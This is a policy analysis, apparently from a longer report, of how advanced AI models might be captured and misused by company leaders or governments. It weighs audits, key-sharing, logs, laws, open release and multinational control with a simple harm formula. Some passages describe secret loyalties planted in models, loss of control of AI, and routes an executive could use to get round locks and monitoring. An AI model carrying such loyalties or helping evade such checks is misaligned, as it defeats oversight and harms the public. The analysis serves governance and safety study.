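An audit should end with a fingerprint of the examined model, because otherwise the company could show auditors a clean model and deploy another. Forethought prefers independent auditors, but suggests that if a company refuses them full access, its own staff could do the deeper work while outsiders do a more limited audit. That compromise offers little protection from the company's leaders, who employ the staff with the better access.

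Outsiders can test the other safeguards too. Charnock and colleagues report that David Rein of METR spent three weeks trying to defeat part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security, and found several new weaknesses. Such tests still need the company's consent.

### What the law requires

Three sets of rules deal with internal use of advanced models. Two are state laws: California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) and New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. The third is the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

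| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Send the state summaries of risk assessments every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses | The same, but the regulator must agree to a different schedule | Describe how the developer uses the model, and protect it against insiders |
| Serious incidents | Report within 15 days | Report within 72 hours | Report within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |
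| Whistleblowers | Protection for employees who handle the risk of serious incidents | No specific protection | Inform staff of the company's protection policy |

Both state laws also require a report within 24 hours if an incident puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The European deadlines are two days for serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five for a serious cybersecurity breach, according to the law firm BCLP. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says the code also expects companies to let staff challenge decisions internally.

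New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that legislators dropped the third-party audits and whistleblower protection included in earlier drafts. The law does require large developers to tell the regulator who owns them. A privately held company must name everyone with a stake of 5% or more, which could help reveal a change of control.

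Both states require a large developer to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including those from internal use, but leave most of the plan's substance to the developer. Delaney and colleagues point out that neither law sets a minimum standard for the plan. If a company promises in its plan to give outsiders a share of the key to its helpful-only models, the state can fine it for breaking the promise, but the company can drop the promise if it publishes the new plan and its reasons within 30 days. The laws therefore do more to help others notice the removal of a measure than to restrict who can remove it.

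The fines are small. Most of California's duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and the maximum fine is $1 million per violation, less than 0.2% of such a developer's annual revenue. Late amendments cut that maximum from $10 million, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. New York can fine a company up to $3 million for each repeat violation.

### What these laws would miss

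SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, escaped control, or committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision. This definition would almost certainly not cover an executive who used a model to read journalists' messages, or one who used it to cause enormous damage by hacking but personally supervised every step.

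The whistleblower rules are also narrow. They protect employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of serious incidents, which may exclude an engineer whom an executive asks to start a model. The same late amendments removed protection for contractors. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that critics had wanted stronger safeguards. Other employees can still rely on California's general whistleblower law, but it mainly helps when they have reason to believe someone has broken a law, and much of what a captor might do with a model could be legal.

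California's emergency services office receives the summaries about internal use, but the state's public records law doesn't give the public access to them. According to Charnock and colleagues, neither SB 53 nor the EU code specifies what developers must disclose about internal models. No California law requires an independent audit either, according to *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026). In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to prepare recommendations on mandatory verification, auditors working inside companies, and kill switches.

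If a company's leaders work with the federal government, the two state laws may not bind the company at all. Both define catastrophic risk to exclude risks from "lawful activity of the federal government", and SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. European regulators are independent of the US government, but they rely largely on what the company reports to them.

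### A power to block dangerous models

On 10 June 2026, two days before the Commerce Department's letter about Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic proposed giving the American government legal power to stop dangerous deployments. The rules would apply only to large developers and cover only four dangers: biological weapons, hacking, loss of control of AI, and automated research that could worsen the other three (Anthropic, 2026).

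Anthropic proposes that developers test their models and publish the results, and that an independent evaluator review them. To stop companies from choosing lenient evaluators, a government agency could rate the evaluators and assign the best ones to companies at random. Anthropic also wants whistleblower protection to cover contractors, and fines to rise with a company's worldwide revenue.

In one version of the plan, the agency could act if a developer had not completed the required reports, if its evaluator was unqualified, had a conflict of interest, or had too little time or access, or if either the developer or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe. The agency could then seek a fine, a ban on new deployments or, in extreme cases, limits on a model already in use.

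In an essay published alongside the plan, Amodei called for mandatory testing. Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026) objects that this would help Anthropic by imposing costs on start-ups and universities. The plan would exempt most of them because it covers only developers with more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or $1 billion in research spending. It might still burden a large competitor that had invested less in testing.

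### Could someone capture the power to block?

A president could use such a power against a company that criticised the government, or to force a favour from one that wanted to launch a product. Some observers already suspected a political motive in June. Semafor's *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* suggested that the limits might be retribution for Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, and Cato Institute (2026) described the power as arbitrary, with few effective constraints.

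Anthropic suggests several safeguards against this. The agency might have to ask a court for each penalty instead of imposing it directly. In an emergency it could impose a restriction first, but the restriction would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it. The agency could not rely on its own opinion of a model's danger and would have to treat equally capable models alike.

The June order would have failed several of these tests. Lutnick's letter named one company's models, did not rest on an independent evaluator's findings, and set no date on which it would expire unless a judge approved it. Rozenshtein argued in Lawfare that Congress would have to set standards and a process if the federal government meant to switch models on and off.

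These safeguards work much better against an agency that does too much than against one that does too little. A judge can reject an unjustified request to block a model, but cannot make the agency file a request when one is warranted. If the government wanted to protect a friendly custodian, the agency could leave it alone. SB 53 has a similar weakness, because only California's attorney general can sue for its fines. Letting several bodies bring a case, such as state attorneys general or a legislative committee, would make it harder for a government to protect a custodian this way, though it would also allow more politically motivated cases.

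The proposal also focuses on deployment. Developers would have to report on risks from their internal models, but it isn't clear that the agency could stop a company from using a model it had never released.

### An executive asks for a helpful-only model

Suppose the chief executive of an AI company wants to break into a rival's network and read its directors' emails. The ordinary model refuses, so the executive tells an engineer to start the helpful-only version that evening without the usual paperwork, claiming it is for an urgent security test. The company has adopted all the technical measures described above and is subject to SB 53.

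| Measure | Effect on the plan | What the executive can do |
|---|---|---|
| Approval by employees | Delays it | Replace those who refuse |
| Approval that needs an outsider's share of the key | Stops use of the locked model | Deceive an outsider, or retrain an ordinary model |
| Fingerprint held outside | None, because the weights have not changed | Nothing needed |
| Log held only by the company | Records it | Switch it off or edit it |
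| Log copied outside | Records it | Stop future copies, which outsiders would notice |
| Attested chips that require a log receipt | Stop unlogged use on those chips | Use other machines |
| Audit for secret loyalties | None, because the model obeys openly | Nothing needed |
| SB 53 | May lead to a fine if the company breaks its published plan | Change the plan, but publicly |

The outsider's share of the key is the strongest obstacle, provided the outsider asks questions, because one who approves everything would be little more of an obstacle than an obedient employee. If the executive describes the work as a test of the company's own defences, a careful outsider could ask which systems it will target and insist that the machines be kept off the internet.

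If this safeguard stops the executive, they might try to retrain an ordinary model instead. The company starts hundreds of copies of its ordinary models, so it can't ask an outsider to approve each one. But it could restrict them to attested chips and approved software, which would make secret retraining much harder. The executive would need only one forgotten copy on an old research server to get around this restriction.

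If the plan succeeds, the outside log may later help investigators, who could compare its record of who used the model and when with the rival's records of the break-in. The engineer might also recognise what had happened. Hacking is a crime, so California's general whistleblower law would probably protect an engineer who reported it to the authorities. By then, the emails would already have been stolen.

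### When the government is helping

Now suppose a president wants the same emails and helps the executive. The government could order the outside key holders to approve the request and forbid them to mention it. It could press an American chip maker to vouch for a machine that does not run the approved software. Federal prosecutors might decline to investigate, and officials could call the operation lawful intelligence work, which would take it outside SB 53's definition of a catastrophic risk.

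Locks can still help if no single government can reach everyone who holds a share of the key. If each of three countries held two of the six shares, any four would have to come from at least two countries. Soldiers who seized the encrypted file could not open it with the shares in their own country, although they might find another copy already running. Sending logs to outside recipients in more than one country could help in a similar way. If American officials silenced the American recipients, a recipient in another country would still see that the records had stopped.

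The US government would be unlikely to let a foreign body hold a share of the key to a model that its army uses, because that would give foreigners a veto. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that a directive of 5 June required agencies to end contracts with AI companies that limit how the government uses their technology. A company that shared the key this way could therefore lose its government contracts.

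Sharing the key among competing American institutions is more realistic. Congress, a court and a state government could each appoint a holder, so a president would have to win over or defy more than one of them. Courts sometimes rule against the executive, as Lin did in August, but a holder who can withhold approval doesn't have to wait months for a judgment. This protection would weaken if one party controlled all three institutions, and a rival developer with an equally strong model might then be better placed to resist.

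## Closed custody, open release and divided control compared

Publishing a model's weights would prevent anyone from having exclusive use of it, even if a company's leaders and a government could together get round most locks, logs and laws. This may seem a simpler protection, but a captor would keep other advantages, and some people would download the model for purposes other than self-defence.

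### What a captor cannot take back

If a captor closes the account of a newspaper that uses a hosted model to search leaked documents, the newspaper loses the model at once. The captor could not withdraw a copy that the newspaper had downloaded to its own machines. Krikorian (2026), Mozilla's chief technology officer, points out in *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?* that revocation belongs to a company's contract with its customers and not to the model. Krikorian means that revocation can't stop criminals who were never customers, but for the same reason it can't stop a newspaper that has its own copy.

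A local copy is also private. In *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, Alex Gladstein, who trains activists with the Human Rights Foundation, imagines a dissident in Iran, India or Thailand who has one night to plan a protest. If she asks a hosted model for help, the provider can read her plans, a government can demand them, and a spy or rogue employee can steal them. Her requests never leave her laptop if she runs the model there. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) contrasts a provider's promise of confidentiality, which it calls a "parchment" guarantee, with the technical guarantee of running the model oneself. Pettit would probably see this as an improvement, since the dissident no longer depends on the provider's goodwill.

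Publication also lets outsiders study a model. They can test, for example, whether it quietly suppresses certain answers or puts hidden flaws into the code it writes. If a captor has given the model a secret loyalty, auditors with the weights are more likely to find it than auditors who can only ask the model questions. They may still miss it, because developers rarely publish the training data.

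The July letter that Microsoft published adds that defenders need models as strong as the attackers'. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) expresses this argument mathematically. Withholding a model delays only people who have no other way to get something as good. An intelligence service might steal the weights, distil the hosted model or build its own, while a hospital's two-person security team can do none of these. If attackers find substitutes faster than defenders do, withholding the model prolongs the attackers' advantage.

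Commey also considers a state that already has an equivalent model. Keeping the model closed then takes nothing from the state, but defenders still go without it. Closure is then worthwhile only if the other misuse and lasting losses it prevents outweigh what defenders lose. A captured custodian is in much the same position as that state, because it has had the model since training ended.

### What a captor keeps

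Publishing one model does not oblige anyone to publish the next. A captor would probably stop releasing weights and keep using newer models, while everyone else relied on the old one or on whatever rival developers published. Open models already trail closed ones by about six months, and companies use their best models internally before selling them. Forethought warns in its report on coups that once AI speeds up AI research, a delay of a few months could become an enormous gap in ability. Astral Codex Ten argues that people with an open model can use it but can't improve on the frontier because they lack the computing power.

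The captor also has more computers. A newspaper that rented 64 accelerators could run one copy of a model the size of Kimi K3, while a large company could run a thousand copies. The captor's copies could examine every computer its opponents own before the newspaper's single copy finished checking the mail server. Smaller models need less hardware, but Gladstein concedes that those small enough for a phone are too weak to run the agents activists need.

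Anyone who rents hardware also depends on its owner. A government working with the captor could order data centres to stop running a particular model, tell hosting sites to remove it, and restrict chip sales. Copies on private machines would survive, but these would mostly be smaller models. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) favours governance through hardware but acknowledges that if one vendor or country owns the mechanisms for checking chips, others become dependent on it, which brings back the imbalance of power the checks were meant to prevent. The paper therefore calls for open standards and for several countries to share oversight.

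People who have their own weights and chips may still depend on a company for the software around the model, which determines what the model can remember, open and do. Krikorian compares these people to farmers who owned their tractors while the manufacturer controlled the tractors' software. A newspaper could still lose its research assistant overnight if the assistant works only through one company's program.

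How much open release helps therefore depends on what the captor does. The ratings below are rough judgements.

| What the captor does | How much people's own copies help |
|---|---|
| Cuts off opponents | A lot: they can continue with an older model |
| Reads users' conversations | A lot, for people who have moved to their own copies |
| Slants the model's answers | Somewhat: people can compare them with answers from earlier copies |
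| Breaks into opponents' computers | Somewhat: opponents can look for their own weaknesses, but with an older model and fewer machines |
| Designs weapons in secret | Little |
| Commands a loyal automated army | Very little |

Open weights are thus a better defence against a censor or a spy than against someone staging a coup. They also help governments that are already repressive, because the police can download the same model as the dissidents they are looking for and usually have more computers. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) mentions reports that the Chinese military used Meta's open models although the licence forbade military use.

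### The comparison as a formula

Five quantities are enough for a simple comparison:

- H is the harm that outside users would do if the weights were public.
- a is the share of H that the levers would stop under closed custody.
- q is the chance that someone captures the custodian.
- T is the harm a captor would do under closed custody.
- r is the share of T that open release would avert.

Under closed custody, the public suffers the outside harm that gets past the levers, plus the expected harm from capture:

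(1 − a)H + qT

Under open release it suffers all the outside harm, but less from capture:

H + q(1 − r)T

Closed custody is better when its total is lower, which simplifies to:

aH > qrT

This is a more detailed version of the earlier condition M > B + p × D, except that it leaves out B, the ordinary benefits of open models. Here aH corresponds to M, the misuse that closure prevents; q corresponds to p; and rT corresponds to D, the extra damage a captor can do because nobody else has the model.

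Suppose H is 100, a is 0.6, q is 0.02 and T is 10,000. Capture is then 100 times as harmful as everything outside users would do with the open model, but has only a 2% chance of happening. For divided control, suppose a falls slightly to 0.55, because several parties take longer to act than one, and q halves to 0.01.

| Arrangement | Harm from outside users | Expected harm from capture | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
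| Closed custody | 40 | 200 | 240 |
| Open release, r = 0.1 | 100 | 180 | 280 |
| Open release, r = 0.4 | 100 | 120 | 220 |
| Divided control | 45 | 100 | 145 |

Open release and closed custody break even at r = 0.3, where both lose 240. If open models also bring ordinary benefits worth 20, the break-even value of r falls to 0.2. If B is zero and q is below 0.6%, closed custody is better at any value of r, because even averting all of the captor's harm would not make up for the extra misuse.

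The value of r is likely to be low if coups cause most of the harm. Suppose nine tenths of T comes from captors who take over a country and one tenth from those who censor and spy. If open release averts 10% of the first kind of harm and 70% of the second, r is 0.16 and closed custody is better. If captors only censored and spied, r might be 0.7, but T would be much smaller. At T = 1,000, open release would be better only if the chance of capture were above about 8.6%. The case for open release is therefore strongest when lesser forms of capture are common, and weak when capture is rare but catastrophic.

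Divided control does well in the table mainly because the example assumes that it halves the chance of capture, but it would beat closed custody at any q below 1.95%. If the parties collude so readily that q stays at 2%, divided control loses 245, slightly more than the 240 lost under closed custody. Deadlock does less harm in this example. Even if disputes kept the levers from stopping any misuse, the total loss would be 200. Deadlock would matter more with a smaller T.

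### Inputs that nobody has measured

Nobody has measured any of the five quantities. Bans by Anthropic and OpenAI suggest that a is above zero, but its size is unknown because no one knows how much misuse the companies miss. H depends partly on how many people would do harm only if they could download the model, which Commey lists among six unmeasured quantities. The others include how quickly attackers and defenders find substitutes, and how often providers' filters block legitimate defensive work. Researchers can study past coups to estimate q and T, but there is no known case of someone capturing an AI company and using its models to take over a country. The value of r, which describes how well people would resist such an attempt, is therefore untested.

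Because data were missing, Commey compared four policies under many assumptions: permanent control, early access for selected defenders before publication, immediate release with safeguards, and immediate release with few restrictions. The starting values set the one-time losses from controlled access, including losses from political capture, at zero. Commey then tried 2,048 combinations of inputs, some of which made these losses positive. Permanent control was the best policy in 25.8% of the combinations where the losses were in the lowest quarter of their range, and in 12.7% of those where they were in the highest quarter.

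Permanent control won in 7.7% of combinations when Commey's study used narrow input ranges, and in 32.3% when it used wide ones. These percentages are shares of the combinations Commey chose, not probabilities, so someone who expects little misuse or frequent capture could get a quite different answer from the same equations.

Using the same value of q for closed custody and open release is another simplification, because the choice between them may change the chance of capture. An exclusive model is more valuable to whoever captures it. Forethought thinks many people would try to seize power only if an easy opportunity came up, and publishing the weights would make this opportunity less attractive. If open release reduced q from 2% to 1.5%, it would lose 235 even at r = 0.1, which is less than closed custody would lose.

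Publication could also make capture more likely. An open model that is good at hacking might help a foreign intelligence service break into the custodian's systems. Astral Codex Ten predicts that a government will ban open weights after the first serious disaster, and a frightened government might then put all advanced AI under one authority. If open release raised q to 2.5%, its loss would be 250 at r = 0.4, and closed custody would again be better.

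### Access for one, for several or for everyone

In their report on coups, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar rate the risk as very high when a single actor has access to a dangerous capability. If several groups have comparable AI, they can notice what one of them is planning, protect their own systems and warn others. If only one group has it, nobody else may even know what is possible. Their assessment is a judgement based on reasoning and the history of coups.

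Denying everyone access to dangerous capabilities would prevent exclusive access only if nobody could get around the restrictions, because the first person who did would be the only one with access. Giving the whole public access would do most to prevent exclusive access, but it would also give the capabilities to terrorists and hostile states. Davidson and his co-authors therefore recommend sharing the capabilities among several trusted parties and having more than one of those parties monitor how they are used.

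Who should get access depends on the capability. People who protect critical systems should get hacking tools first, but their use should be monitored because someone who claims to be repairing a weakness might exploit it. Employees and outside auditors should share AI research tools so that no small team can give a model a loyalty that others can't detect. The three authors would usually make political strategy tools available to the public. A party with the only superhuman AI campaign adviser could dominate an election, but it would have less of an advantage if its opponents had the same adviser.

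Equal access to a model is not enough if one party has far more computers, as the report also notes. A legislature allowed to run ten copies of a model could not compete with a president who can run a million. The parties would need funding for enough computing power to check one another's work.

Sharing also creates security risks, since every extra holder might leak or misuse the capability. The parties can reduce these risks by letting most of them run a model without giving them the weights. But then they depend on whoever operates the machines, so at least some of them need a copy of the weights or a share of the key.

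### Rival companies

Competition already divides control to some extent. A newspaper that loses access to one company's model can switch to another's. Rivals also have the expertise to spot wrongdoing and a commercial reason to expose it. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) considers whether Western countries should merge their efforts to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all economically useful work. It argues that a single project could promise to sell access widely and accept oversight, then later break those promises. Competing companies, by contrast, have to keep selling good services to survive.

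Rival companies can also supply AI systems to check each other's work. An army could have one company's model inspect the robots that another company's model controls. This works only if the two models are independent. If both companies designed their robots with the same AI system, a loyalty hidden in that system could end up in all the robots.

More companies also mean more opportunities for capture. If each of three companies has an independent 2% chance of being captured, there is a 5.9% chance that at least one is. To make up for this, the other companies would have to avert about two thirds of the harm. They might do so if their models are equally good, but probably not if the captor's model is a year ahead. Someone who wants exclusive access would have to capture all three, and the chance of that is 8 in a million.

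That last figure is far too reassuring because the companies could fail together, which is the main weakness of this arrangement. Three chief executives could agree to refuse service to the same critics, or one government could press all of them at once. A government that needs only one willing supplier may find it more easily when there are more companies to ask. Competition can also push developers to skip safety tests to launch first, which would increase the harm from outside users. Forethought thinks regulation could limit this and that companies may also compete on safety, but it is unsure which tendency is stronger.

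A rival could be a research commons rather than a company. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski proposes an open commons that would give independent scientists advanced models and a great deal of computing power. Konwinski admits that it could not match the largest companies' budgets. It would be unlikely to stop a captor by itself, but its researchers could recognise what a captor was doing without needing the captor's permission to work.

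### A multinational project

Several governments could hold a model jointly. Forethought prefers the precedent of Intelsat, an international organisation that ran a global network of communications satellites. Members voted in proportion to their use of the system, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*. COMSAT, a private company that the American government set up, managed Intelsat for its first 15 years. Intelsat itself became a private company in 2001.

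Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) adapts this model. Nine countries would found the project: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would have 52% of the votes, enough to settle ordinary matters alone. Major decisions, such as releasing weights or deploying a model, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders.

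The founders would also have physical safeguards against one another. Half the data centres would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches. Each founder would hold part of the encrypted weights, and six of the nine would have to agree before anyone could decrypt them. According to Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), these safeguards are meant to let the other governments oppose one that becomes more authoritarian. A company's board might be a weaker check, since its chief executive could collude with the directors or ignore them.

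Deadlock is the main weakness. The other countries have only 48% of the votes between them, so no major decision can pass without the United States. Any four founders can also block one. A dangerous model might stay in service while ministers argue if withdrawing it counts as a decision about deployment. Letting each founder use a kill switch alone would solve this, but would make wrongful use more likely. If each has a 1% chance of using it wrongly in a given year, the chance that at least one will is almost 9%. The project could require more countries to restart a model than to stop one, and limit how long a single country can keep it off.

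A multinational project can also be captured as a whole. Its members would stop training the most advanced models anywhere else, so it would have few or no rivals, and there may be no one left to resist. If this reduced the chance of capture to 0.5% but tripled the harm to 30,000, the expected harm from capture would be 150, compared with 100 in the divided-control example. Forethought's 2024 note concludes that centralising Western development would probably do more harm than good, while its January 2026 proposal tentatively favours an international project. Both express a lot of uncertainty.

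The American share makes the project more realistic but weakens it as a check on Washington. The founders would need the United States to join, and it would be unlikely to join without a large say. But a captured American government could decide many matters by itself and would have half the data centres on its own soil. Encryption would protect the stored weights, but not necessarily copies already running, and the foreign kill switches would help only if someone used them before the captor disconnected them.

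### Delayed open release

A third option is to keep a model closed for a fixed period and then publish it. This gives defenders time to repair weaknesses and limits how long the custodian has exclusive access.

Delaying publication doesn't automatically combine the advantages of closed and open models. Suppose half the outside harm would occur before publication, when the levers still work, and half after. With H = 100 and a = 0.6, the outside harm is 70. If immediate publication would avert 40% of a captor's harm but late publication only 20%, the expected harm from capture is 160. The total is then 230, halfway between 240 for closed custody and 220 for open release. Delay beats both only if defenders use the time well, for example if their repairs prevent another 20 of the outside harm and so reduce the total to 210.

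Commey has a formula for the chance that defenders finish before attackers get an equivalent model and before publication:

μ ÷ (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

μ and λ are the average rates at which defenders finish and attackers find a substitute, and τ is the length of the delay in years. If defenders take two years on average and attackers three months, μ is 0.5 and λ is 4. A one-year delay then gives the defenders an 11% chance, and even an endless delay gives them only one in nine. With Commey's starting values, where defenders take about five months and attackers just over a year, a six-month delay gives them a chance of about 60%.

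If the custodian is captured, defenders cannot finish their defenses before the attacker has the model, because the captor already has it when the delay before release begins. The delay also gives the captor time to train the next model before anyone else gets the current one.

The custodian might also never publish. Commey assumes that the developer keeps its word, but a captor would have a motive to keep finding safety problems. Özcan and colleagues want developers to open a model when credible evidence shows that they can control its risks, rather than in response to ideology or commercial pressure. This condition is a sensible protection against outside users, but it gives a captor a plausible excuse for delay. A fixed release date would remove that excuse, but the weights would then come out even if testers found a serious danger the day before.

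Independent outsiders could make the promise harder to break. The custodian could deposit encrypted copies of the weights in several countries and divide the key among outsiders, who would publish it on the agreed date unless most of them voted for a short extension. A captor could then not block publication alone, and a single frightened or corrupt key holder could not publish early. But the arrangement has to be in place before the capture, and it covers only the models already deposited.
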